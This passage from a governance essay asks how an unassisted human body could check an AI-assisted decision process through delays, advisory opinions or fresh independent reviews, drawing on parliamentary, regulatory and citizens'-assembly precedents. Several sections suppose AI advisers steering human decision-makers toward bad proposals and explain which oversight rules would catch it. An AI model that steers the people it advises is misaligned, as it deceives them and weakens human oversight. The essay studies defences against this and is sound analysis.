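According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), these conditions add up to a delay of at least 13 months. But that period starts at the Commons' second reading, before the Lords have seen the bill. If the Commons then takes six months to pass it, the Lords may hold it for only about seven.

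The Lords can delay a money bill, which deals only with taxation or public spending, for just a month. They keep a binding veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot use the override to put off an election. The override also does not apply to private bills, which affect only particular people or organisations, or to bills that start in the Lords.

Only seven bills have become law this way, as UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* lists them:

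| Act | What it did |
|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act 1914 | Gave Ireland its own parliament, though the Act never took effect |
| Welsh Church Act 1914 | Ended the Church of England's official status in Wales |
| Parliament Act 1949 | Cut the Lords' delay from two years to one |
| War Crimes Act 1991 | Allowed British trials for certain Nazi war crimes |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999 | Introduced voting by party list |
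| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000 | Equalised the age of consent for gay men |
| Hunting Act 2004 | Banned hunting wild mammals with dogs in England and Wales |

The Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass the 1949 Act, which shortened the delay that the procedure had left to the Lords. The House of Lords Library records that several constitutional lawyers doubted this was legal, but the country's highest court upheld the Act in 2005. An AI-assisted process with an ordinary override could shorten the delay held by a body that works without AI in the same way, so the constitution should require that body's consent to the change.

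### The assisted dying bill

The latest attempt to use the procedure ended before the Lords could reject the bill a second time. In June 2025 the Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to let some terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose an assisted death. An ordinary MP, not the government, had proposed it, and Parliament debates such bills only on Fridays. Opponents in the Lords filed more than 1,200 amendments, and the bill ran out of time in April 2026 without being voted down there, according to Associated Press' *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026). Seven peers tabled or sponsored more than 800 of them, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*.

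Another MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced an identical bill in June so that the Commons could override the Lords if they blocked it again. The Hansard Society had thought it almost impossible in practice for a bill without government backing to pass this way. Humanists UK (2026), which supports assisted dying, replied that the Act plainly covers such bills and that in 1911 MPs rejected an attempt to exclude them.

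Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) reports that the Commons rejected the returned bill on 11 September by 286 votes to 270. The Acts require the Commons to pass a bill twice, so they never came into play and the disagreement was not settled.

The delay still seems to have changed the outcome, because it forced a second vote, which the bill lost. It is less clear that anyone had learned much in the meantime. Votes in favour fell by 44 and votes against fell by five, so the bill failed because support shrank, not because opposition grew. The change of prime minister may also have mattered, since Starmer had voted for the bill and Burnham abstained. Whether the second decision was better than the first depends on one's view of assisted dying.

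The way the Lords caused the delay is easier to criticise. More than 100 peers wrote to MPs saying that a small minority had undermined trust in the chamber by talking the bill out. An unassisted body could avoid this with a deadline. If a majority of its 100 members have not voted to object within, say, three months, the proposal goes ahead, even if seven members ask for more time.

The Acts also discourage the Commons from improving a bill during the delay, because the override works only on the same text. The Hansard Society's *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill and using the Parliament Act?* (2026) explains a partial way round this. In the second session, the Commons can send the Lords the old bill with a separate list of suggested amendments. Any amendments the Lords accept go into the bill. If the Lords reject the bill, the original becomes law without the amendments.

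An unassisted body would face the same problem. If the assisted process may rewrite a proposal freely before overriding the body's objection, the body will not have reviewed the version that takes effect. If the process may not change the proposal at all, it has a reason to ignore what it learns. A better rule might allow only changes that answer the body's published objections, and have a court check compliance.

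### France, Norway and Spain

The French constitution of 1791 gave Louis XVI a longer delay than the Lords had after 1911. If he refused a decree, it became law only after the next two legislatures had passed it in the same terms, and each legislature was to sit for two years. He refused decrees against nobles who had fled abroad and against priests who would not swear loyalty to the constitution. By the spring of 1792 France was at war, and many people in Paris thought he was protecting the enemy. A crowd broke into his palace that June to demand that he withdraw his vetoes. In August an uprising brought down the monarchy, before any later legislature had the chance to override him.

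In an emergency, a delay of several years is little different from a binding veto, and people who cannot wait that long may get rid of whoever is delaying them.

Norway's constitution of 1814 also let the parliament, the Storting, override the king's veto by passing the same bill in three successive terms, with an election before each. The Storting voted to abolish the nobility in 1815 and 1818, and the king refused both times. It voted for abolition again in 1821, and the bill became law.

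The arrangement later broke down over constitutional amendments, because the constitution did not make clear whether the king could block them permanently. By 1880 three successive Stortings had voted to bring ministers into their debates. The king still refused to approve the change, and in 1884 a court of impeachment removed his prime minister. As with the 1949 Act, the dispute arose from a change to the rules about who could overrule whom.

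Spain's Senate has a much weaker power. It has two months to veto or amend a bill. The lower house, the Congress, can then override a veto at once with an absolute majority of its members, or after two months with a simple majority of those voting. In May 2024 the Senate vetoed an amnesty for people involved in the Catalan independence movement. The Congress, which needed 176 votes, overrode the veto 16 days later by 177 to 172. A delay that short leaves almost no time for new evidence, but to override a veto that quickly, the Congress must show that more than half of its members want the law.

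### What can happen during a delay

Proposers sometimes offer amendments to avoid the wait. In 1977 the Labour government dropped ship-repairing companies from its bill to nationalise the aircraft and shipbuilding industries, and the Lords passed the rest. The bill was one of three that the Lords accepted after the Commons reintroduced them in a second session.

Ministers also make concessions when nobody uses the Parliament Acts. The political scientists Meg Russell and Maria Sciara studied government defeats in the Lords after 1999 and found that ministers largely accepted about four in ten. But most of those disputes ended within a single session, so the figure reflects the Lords' general influence, not the effect of a year's delay. There seems to be no good count of how often long-delayed bills changed. The Lords also often back down because they expect to be overridden, though the Hansard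 Society says nobody can accurately estimate how often.

The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* notes that an election between the two sessions has no formal effect on the procedure, though a new government may drop the bill. Elections would do little for a society whose assisted process doesn't face them, but replacing some of the people in that process before they vote again might have a similar effect.

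Public attention is harder to measure, and more of it isn't always good. While the Lords held up the bill for Irish self-government, unionists who opposed it and nationalists who supported it formed rival militias. War broke out in Europe before the Act could take effect, and the Act never did. A delay over the division of space would likewise give claimants time to prepare to seize what they wanted, unless someone could enforce the default in the meantime.

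### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worthwhile if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 12-month delay has a 5% chance of exposing an error that would do 100 units of harm, and that each month of delay does 0.3 units. The delay then prevents 5 units on average and causes 3.6, so it is worthwhile. If a 24-month delay raises the chance only to 6%, it prevents 6 units on average and causes 7.2, which makes it worse than no delay.

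A delay that passes this test can still be too long, because each extra month should pay for itself. Here it must add at least 0.3 percentage points to the chance of finding the error. If each month exposes the same fraction of the errors still hidden, the figures above imply that the best delay is just under eight months:

| Length of delay | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
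| 12 months | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 6.0 | 7.2 | −1.2 |

The delay should also apply only when the body objects. In the earlier worked example without steering, about 9.5% of approved proposals are bad, compared with 21.5% of those the body then objects to. If a year's delay has a 5% chance of exposing an error in a proposal the body objects to, it has only about a 2.2% chance for the average approved proposal. Delaying every approved proposal by a year would therefore gain 2.2 and lose 3.6.

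A suspensive veto is attractive because it does less harm than a binding one when the body wrongly rejects a good proposal, since the proposal is usually delayed rather than lost.

However, the expected gain from a year's delay falls below 3.6 if the assisted process corrects or drops the proposal less than 72% of the time after someone exposes an error. An honest process might well meet that threshold, but one whose AI advisers are steering it might accept a clever explanation of why the error does not matter and pass the proposal again. The suspensive veto is therefore much better at catching accidental errors than at stopping steering, unless the delay is long enough for someone to discover the steering itself.

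### Setting the clock

Faster AI progress seems to be a reason for shorter delays. If better advisers found errors three times as quickly in the example above, the best delay would fall from almost eight months to about five, and its net gain would rise from 1.7 to 3.9.

But some objections are not about errors of fact. In Forethought's *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Stefan Torges separates two things people call reflection: learning, which means coming to more accurate beliefs, and becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning enormously, but he thinks becoming takes experience and practice, and so happens at the pace of a human life.

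He argues that learning what you would conclude after reflection is different from reaching that conclusion yourself. Suppose an AI system simulates a person's future and reports that, after enough thought, they would give up their desire for revenge. The person still wants revenge and has to decide whether the simulated person's opinion should count. There are also many ways to simulate reflection, and they might give different answers. Handing the decision to an AI system does not avoid the choice, because the person must first decide whether it should follow their present values or the ones they might come to have.

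The assisted process might ask to skip the delay imposed by a suspensive veto because its models predict that the 100 would approve the division of space after 20 years of thought. On Torges's view, people could take that forecast into account, but they would still have to deliberate themselves.

The argument is weaker for someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers. Torges accepts that AI could then help find those answers faster, but says people would still need to understand them well enough to care about acting on them. That is plausible, although people sometimes act on moral advice they only half understand, and it may be good that they do.

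He also, perhaps unintentionally, gives a reason to doubt very long delays. He warns against handing the future to simulated descendants of ourselves, because after thousands of years of reflection they would seem alien to us. A real delay of several generations would also leave the decision to people with unfamiliar values. Those people would at least have lived through the changes and would live with the result, but the people who asked for the delay would not get to decide.

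The two kinds of reflection may need delays of different lengths. If the body doubts a forecast of how fast probes can travel, six months of checking with better tools may be enough. If it objects to permanent ownership, six months will probably change few minds. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, a fairly quick change for a moral question. A compromise of two years for every objection might suit neither kind of reflection, since it would be too long for checking facts and too short for people to rethink what they want.

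A long delay is justified only when waiting does little harm. Suppose a 20-year delay has a 15% chance of changing people's minds about a mistake that would do 100 units of harm. If waiting does 0.3 units of harm a month, the delay does 72 units of harm to prevent an expected 15. The two would be equal at about 0.06 units a month. A rate that low might be realistic for decisions about distant galaxies if a ban on launches holds, but not for a new medicine.

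Someone would have to decide whether an objection gets the short delay or the long one. Members who want the long delay would say their objection is about values, and many objections are about both facts and values. One answer is to start every objection with the short delay. When it ends, the 100 could vote again, and the long delay would start only if a majority accepted the facts and still objected.

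The length of the delay could also rise with a proposal's estimated impact. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (Montenegro, 2026) proposes a similar rule for the turnout a vote requires, though it tests the idea only in simplified simulations. Someone outside the AI-assisted process should estimate the impact, because those inside it would have an incentive to describe their proposals as minor.

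### How the assisted process may override an objection

The simplest override is the British one, where the same process approves the same proposal again. This works if people were careless or angry the first time, but it doesn't correct a lasting bias in the AI advisers, because a process steered by that bias would approve a bad proposal just as readily the second time.

Many constitutions instead require a larger majority to override a veto. The United States Congress, for example, needs two thirds of each house to override the president. Requiring a larger majority protects people who would lose badly from a proposal that would otherwise barely pass. It is less useful against steering, because a slant shared by the advisers could produce a 90% vote almost as easily as a 55% one.

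The third option is a fresh process, with new people and independently built advisers, who reach their own conclusion before seeing the first one. If it has the same error rates as the original process has without steering, and its mistakes are independent, it would approve only 10% of the bad proposals that reached it and 95% of the good ones. Even if steering had made the original process approve everything, the fresh one would stop most of the damage.

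It would be difficult to make the fresh process's judgments independent of the original's. In the model that Li and Hai use, if the two processes' judgments had a correlation of 0.6, the fresh process would approve about 39% of the bad proposals that an unsteered original had approved, instead of the 10% expected if the judgments were independent. Buying advice from a second company might not be enough, because the errors of different companies' models overlap so much. A fresh process would also be expensive, and building advisers that were actually different might take months.

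Spain's choice between a larger majority now and a simple majority later suggests a way to combine these rules. The assisted process could override an objection as soon as a fresh process with independent advisers agreed with it, or it could wait out the full delay and approve the proposal again itself. This would give it a reason to fund a real test of its advice, and the body's objection would still cause a delay if nobody could build independent advisers. The unassisted body or a court should choose who builds them, since the assisted process would have an incentive to avoid the delay by picking the advisers most likely to agree.

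## Advisory opinions and what happens when they become binding

An advisory opinion leaves the assisted process free to adopt the division of space immediately, even if the 100 oppose it. Whether it does so depends on what it would lose by ignoring them, and a constitution can increase that loss.

### How advice gains force

Publication alone gives the opinion a little force. Claimants who would lose from the division can quote the 100's objection, and neutral people may start to doubt a proposal they had assumed was sound. If everyone ignores the opinion, it doesn't affect the assisted process.

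A stronger rule requires the authority to reply with reasons, saying which points it accepts and why it rejects the rest. Governments find this a nuisance because officials have to look for good reasons, and giving bad ones in public is embarrassing. AI advisers would remove most of the nuisance, since they could write a fluent answer to every objection within minutes, whether or not the objection was correct. So the duty would probably restrain an AI-assisted process less than it restrains a ministry. One remedy is to let the 100 members vote on whether the reply answers their point, and publish the result.

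Even with a deadline, the authority can avoid ever replying unless missing the deadline has a consequence. The simplest rule is that an irreversible proposal cannot take effect until the reply is public.

The constitution could also send a proposal to a referendum if the 100 object and the authority still wants to adopt it. This reduces Lafont's worry about deferring blindly to a panel, because the panel decides only that everyone should vote. But the voters would have their own AI advisers, so a referendum gives up some of the protection against steering.

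Advice can be better than a veto if the authority is good at recognising which objections are right. In the earlier worked example without steering, with 100 good and 100 bad proposals, a binding veto prevented 6.5 wrong approvals and caused 23.75 wrong rejections, or about 3.7 wrong rejections for each wrong approval prevented. If the authority accepted two thirds of all objections regardless of merit, both numbers would fall by a third and the ratio would stay the same, so advice would act as a weaker veto. But if it accepted 80% of the objections to bad proposals and 40% of the objections to good ones, advice would prevent 5.2 wrong approvals and cause 9.5 wrong rejections, lowering the ratio to about 1.8.

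A steered authority might ignore every objection, and then the advice would prevent nothing. Even for an honest authority, the 80% and 40% are invented, and it matters a lot whether real authorities choose as well as those figures assume.

### Ireland's referendums

Ireland is the usual example of successful advice from ordinary citizens. Its Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens chosen at random, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to respond to each report in parliament within four months and, if it accepted a constitutional change, to say when it would hold a referendum.

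The convention recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. On the same day, 73% rejected the convention's proposal to let people under 35 become president. A third referendum, in 2018, removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. The convention made roughly 40 recommendations, so most never reached voters. The government had promised a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, for example, but dropped the idea in 2015.

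A citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair then considered abortion, among other subjects. It recommended a much more liberal law than many politicians had expected. After a parliamentary committee examined the assembly's report, 66% of voters voted in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban.

An authority can also alter advice before passing it on. A later assembly on gender equality wanted to replace the constitution's clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government offered voters softer wording, under which the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 74% voted against it. Some opponents thought the wording too weak and others disliked the change altogether, so the result does not show how the assembly's version would have done.

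Referendums made the advice of Ireland's deliberative bodies binding, but the government decided which proposals went to a vote. If the people running an AI-assisted process had that choice, they could keep the objections they feared most from reaching voters.

### "Without filter" in France

In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised that proposals from a convention of 150 citizens chosen by lot would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The convention's task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions.

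The Citizens' Convention for the Climate made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three: a 110 km/h limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. That December he said a text was not the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it.

The environmental news site Reporterre counted the results in early 2021, while the main climate bill was on its way to parliament. It estimated that the government had adopted about 10% of the proposals unchanged, altered or weakened 37% and dropped 53%. The government's count was much more favourable, partly because it included partially adopted proposals. For example, the convention had asked for a ban on domestic flights where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half.

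The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals. They seem to have lost more faith in the promise made to them than in such conventions, since they gave 7.7 to the idea that conventions could improve democratic life.

Macron's "without filter" promise was probably a mistake. Nobody had agreed what it required when a proposal was vague, expensive or in conflict with another one, and no rule let the citizens enforce their own reading. A modest promise with a clear procedure would have been more useful to them.

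### A permanent council in German-speaking Belgium

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, which has about 80,000 inhabitants, gives citizens' assemblies an advisory role. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months. The council chooses topics and calls an assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot, to deliberate on each one.

An assembly presents its recommendations to a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister, who must reply in public and explain any refusals. The council then follows up, and about a year later the committee and minister return to report on progress. The follow-up and progress report are useful additions to the duty to reply, because a government can accept a proposal and then do nothing.

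Assemblies have considered topics including care for the elderly, inclusive education and housing. A reliable count of the proposals adopted, altered and dropped is hard to find. Many recommendations ask for gradual improvements, such as better conditions for care workers, and it is unclear how much the government must do to have carried them out.

### Which advice authorities take

In 2020 the OECD reviewed nearly 300 deliberative processes, but it had usable information about the official response to only 55. In about three quarters of those, the authority had implemented more than half of the recommendations. The share across all the processes is probably lower, because governments have more reason to publish their response when they have implemented many recommendations.

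In a 2018 study, Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities. Proposals were less likely to be implemented if they cost more, challenged existing policy or had little support within the municipality. Better-run processes had more of their proposals implemented, but the characteristics of the proposals mattered most.

None of this suggests that authorities are good at recognising which objections are right. Cost is a legitimate reason to refuse, but an objection to the division of space would by definition challenge the assisted process's own work, and Spanish municipalities tended not to take advice of that kind. Cost would probably be less of an obstacle, because the 100 would be asking the process to abandon something, which is usually cheaper than building what the French convention wanted.

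### The FDA and its expert committees

An authority might choose better when it understands the subject as well as its advisers do. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, asks committees of mostly outside experts to vote on some drugs, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare. It approved 97% of the new drugs the committees supported and declined to approve 67% of those they opposed. Of the 25 new-drug decisions that went against the committee's vote, 20 were approvals.

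An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), seemed to find the opposite. It covered 2008 to 2015 and found the FDA less willing than its committees to approve products. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time and was more restrictive than they were in three quarters of those cases.

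Most of this disagreement seems to come from how long the researchers followed each vote. The earlier study stopped after a year. In Daval and colleagues' data, one year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 new drugs that a committee supported and had approved eight that a committee opposed. By November 2022, it had approved more drugs from both groups, so the first number had fallen to five and the second had risen to 20.

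A negative advisory vote at the FDA looks a little like a suspensive veto. Among drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The negative vote did not necessarily cause the longer wait, since drugs with weak evidence would have taken longer anyway, and companies may have used the time to collect better data. But the FDA usually did not ask the committee to review the new data. It held repeat votes on only eight drugs, and the committee switched from opposing approval to supporting it for six of them.

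If the assisted process answers an unassisted body's objection with new evidence, the body's 100 members should see that evidence and have a chance to reconsider before the proposal takes effect.

High rates of agreement are also hard to interpret. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, the advisers may predict the agency's decision, or the agency may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* cites a consultancy's finding that the agency agreed with every recommendation in 2022, which could mean that the advice was excellent or that the agency asked questions unlikely to produce disagreement.

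The FDA's best-known departure from an advisory committee's vote was its 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the committee had voted against almost unanimously. Three committee members resigned in protest. They could not reverse the approval, but the dispute damaged the agency's reputation, and fear of another dispute presumably gives later votes some of their influence.

### Whether the FDA asks at all

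The FDA can avoid an awkward opinion by not calling a committee meeting. Meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues also cite research showing that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

The committees almost stopped meeting after Marty Makary became commissioner in spring 2025. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms* describes a nine-month gap that ended on 1 May 2026, shortly before Makary left. His temporary successors called several meetings that summer. The committee for cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, and the agency could wait until two days before a meeting to name the rest.

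Advisory committees commonly fill seats with temporary members. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that they made up half of the participants at 88 meetings. Their majority recommendation matched the FDA's later action slightly more often than the permanent members' did (87.5% versus 80.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

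In July, the committee voted 9–3 against Capricor's cell therapy for a heart condition caused by muscular dystrophy, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust after Makary*. The next day it voted 10–3 for Replimune's melanoma drug, although FDA reviewers had called the company's main trial "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability* reports that the FDA, which had rejected Replimune's drug twice, granted it accelerated approval in August, while Capricor faced a possible delay.

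Replimune's approval may not have been due to the committee alone, because the agency's leaders had also changed. In July another panel had narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called this a victory for the health secretary's agenda. The leadership had changed again by December, when Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported that some analysts expected no full-time chief before the end of the president's term. Because the rules let the agency decide when to ask for advice, each new leader can change how much it gets.

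The constitution should therefore require the assisted process to seek an opinion on every irreversible proposal. It should also set how the members are chosen before anyone knows what the next proposal will contain.

### How Japan's citizens gained the power to prosecute

Japan's Prosecution Review Commissions are panels of laypeople that at first could only give advice and later gained the power to make binding decisions. Japanese prosecutors may decline to charge someone even when the evidence is strong. Japan created the commissions in 1948, during the American occupation, so that ordinary people could review those refusals. Each has 11 members, chosen by lot from the electoral roll for six-month terms.

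A victim or another complainant can ask a commission to review a prosecutor's refusal to indict, and a commission can also start a review itself. Six members, a simple majority, can find the refusal proper or improper, but a finding that the prosecutor should indict requires eight votes. Until 2009 all these findings were advisory, and prosecutors who reconsidered a case usually refused again.

Since May 2009, a vote to indict has worked as follows:

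1. At least eight of the 11 members vote that the prosecutor should indict.
2. The prosecutor has three months to reconsider, with a possible extension of up to three more.
3. If the prosecutor refuses again or does not act in time, the commission holds a second review. A lawyer must advise it, and it must hear the prosecutor's explanation.
4. If at least eight members again vote to indict, the decision binds. A court appoints a lawyer to conduct the prosecution.

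These thresholds filter out cases with only moderate public support. Suppose 60% of the population would favour an indictment after hearing the evidence, and each review draws 11 people at random. The chance of at least six votes is about 75%, but the chance of at least eight is 30%, or about 9% for both reviews. With 80% support, the chance of at least eight votes in both reviews rises to about 70%. Actual commission members hear from lawyers and influence each other, so the true figures will differ.

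The reform is the closest thing to a natural experiment on making advisory opinions binding, but the effect of that change is hard to isolate. The reform also added a second review and a legal adviser, and Japan began using lay judges in serious criminal trials on the same day.

### How the forced prosecutions ended

Commissions review around 2,000 refusals in a typical year. They forced only nine prosecutions between 2010 and 2016, and very few since. Johnson and Hirayama (2019), in *Japan’s Reformed Prosecution Review Commission*, evaluate the first eight. The nine cases ended like this:

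| Case | Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Crush on a footbridge in Akashi, 2001 | Deputy police chief | Dismissed because the time limit for prosecution had passed |
| Train derailment at Amagasaki, 2005 | Three former railway presidents | Acquitted |
| Sale of unlisted shares in Okinawa | Company president | Acquitted |
| Political funds | Ichiro Ozawa, a leading politician | Acquitted |
| Collision near the Senkaku Islands, 2010 | Chinese trawler captain | Dismissed because the court could not serve the indictment in China |
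| Assault at a bar in Tokushima | Town mayor | Convicted and fined 9,000 yen |
| Alleged sexual assault in Kagoshima | Golf coach | Acquitted |
| Injury during judo practice in Nagano | Instructor | Convicted, with a suspended prison sentence |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Three Tokyo Electric executives | Acquitted at trial and on appeal |

Only two of the nine ended in conviction, and one of those resulted in a small fine.

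The Tokyo Electric case was the most important. In 2008 the company's engineers used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The executives asked for further study and did not build defences against a wave of that height. The plant lost power after the March 2011 tsunami, and more than 40 people, mostly hospital patients, died in connection with the evacuation.

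Prosecutors twice declined to charge former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and two former vice-presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. Citizens voted to indict them in 2014 and again in 2015. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, holding that the earthquake assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. The High Court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final.

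### Whether the acquittals show bad judgment

Prosecutors in Japan win more than 99% of their cases because they rarely bring one they might lose. The commissions, each made up of 11 citizens, see only the cases that prosecutors refused, so even citizens with very good judgment would lose many of them. Those losses therefore don't necessarily show that the citizens were wrong and the prosecutors were right.

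In Japan, a court can also overrule prosecutors by ordering a trial when someone complains that an official has abused their authority. The results allow a rough comparison with the commissions. The Ministry of Justice's *White paper on crime 2012* (2012) reports that 19 defendants received a final judgment by this route between 1949 and 2011, and nine of them were convicted. Trials ordered by judges therefore also ended without a conviction about half the time. The commissions' record is worse, at two convictions among 13 defendants, but the numbers are small and the cases were different.

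A court must be sure of guilt to convict, but someone can reasonably think a case should go to trial without being sure how it should end. If the commission was asking whether the public deserved a hearing about Fukushima, the acquittals do not show that it answered wrongly. The trial brought out internal emails and testimony about the 15.7-metre estimate in open court. Professional judges also disagreed with each other. In 2022 a civil court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the accident, but a higher court overturned that judgment in 2025.

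However, a criminal trial is a heavy burden on the defendant. The Tokyo Electric executives spent years as accused criminals. Ozawa's party suspended him while he was on trial, at a time when he might have competed to lead the country. In *Prosecution Review Commissions, the Public Interest, and the Rights of the Accused*, the legal scholar Carl Goodman objects that nobody can review the commissions' decision to force a prosecution, which exposes citizens to retribution and the political system to manipulation. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune thought the commissions seemed to bend to public opinion in political cases and large accidents, and warned that a run of acquittals could reduce public confidence in the system. In June 2012 the justice minister called for a review of the forced indictment system.

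Ozawa's case is the most troubling. Before the second vote, prosecutors gave the commission a report of an interview with one of his former aides that included statements the aide had not made. The citizens on the commission could not have known this from the papers they had. They were formally independent and had a binding power, but they depended for their facts on the prosecutors they were checking.

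On balance, I would defend the Tokyo Electric and railway prosecutions for the hearings they provided, but not the Ozawa one. Someone could reasonably reject all three, on the view that a criminal charge should require a likely conviction. Prosecutors in England normally need to think a conviction is more likely than not before charging someone.

For an unassisted body, the useful part of the Japanese design is that the citizens' decision sends a case to somebody else. The 100 could have the power to force a public hearing on the division of space, where an independent advocate would argue against it and question the people who prepared it. The main drawback would be delay, rather than the harm an innocent defendant can suffer in Japan. The advocate should also be able to obtain the original data, because otherwise the hearing could be based on the same false report as the vote.

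The 2009 reform probably has effects beyond the forced trials. A prosecutor who receives eight votes for indictment now knows that citizens can take the case away, and may bring charges before they do. Those cases would not appear among the nine. The size of this effect is unclear, but it could easily matter more than the trials.

### Meta's Oversight Board

A single body can have both advisory and binding powers, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Meta created the board to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and it began taking cases in 2020. Its members are experts and public figures, so it resembles the unassisted body only in its powers.

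When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a particular post, Meta must remove or restore it as the board decides, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may refuse the recommendations.

By late 2025 the board had decided well over 100 cases. Meta has generally carried out the binding decisions, which are easy to follow because each concerns only one or a few posts. The board had also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had implemented or was implementing about three quarters of them. That is a high rate for advice, but it includes partial implementation, and many of the recommendations were small, such as explaining a rule more clearly.

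In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as the binding order required, but declined to follow the advisory recommendation to suspend him.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily. The board's binding power over posts did not allow it to stop the changes, which affected far more people than any of its cases.

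The unassisted body would have the opposite problem if its veto covered only irreversible proposals. It could block the largest decisions but only advise on the many small ones that lead up to them.

### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies think that advice could have force without legal power behind it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, apply this idea to the race to build more powerful AI. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

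They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem taken from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so they leave only if they expect others to leave. Similarly, a company or country might prefer a shared slowdown but race because it fears its rivals will.

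A trusted assembly could help two countries slow down together without forcing them to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down together is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. If the assembly raised both countries' estimates of that likelihood from 30% to 50%, both would slow down.

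Landemore and Tang say this kind of assurance needs verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, which would help with verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and use the companies' own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. The assembly is meant to be that witness.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a country assigns a payoff of 12 to racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down, it will race even when it is certain that the rival will slow down. No witness can solve that problem, because it isn't caused by a lack of trust. Governments may well differ in their preferences here, and may not know their own until they think they are winning.

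It is also unclear why rival governments would believe the assembly. Its members could say with some authority what risks people are willing to accept, but they would have to rely on the evaluators to inspect an AI system, much as Japan's commissions relied on prosecutors.

Landemore described a related plan in an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI. People would then deliberate online with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the draft. She acknowledges that AI models compress the world's moral diversity, which is one reason for the later stages. But by the time the global assembly met, AI systems would have framed much of what it discussed. A body working without AI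 would need to start from its own questions, or at least be free to discard the draft.

Landemore compares the result's legal force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and anyone who ignored it would damage their own reputation. She also mentions firmer penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from arrangements to supply computer chips. These are closer to coercion and would depend on governments that had already decided to cooperate.

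She concedes that countries which signed the declaration violate it daily, and says such a norm gains influence over decades. That pace would be acceptable for a society planning a long reflection, but it is too slow for a race in which the leading systems change every few months. An advisory body would have to build its reputation much faster, perhaps through a few early opinions that proved right on questions people could check.

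Some of the groundwork exists. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global citizens' assembly that would start with climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such deliberation into international AI governance, was holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

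## Deciding when AI-assisted advisers disagree

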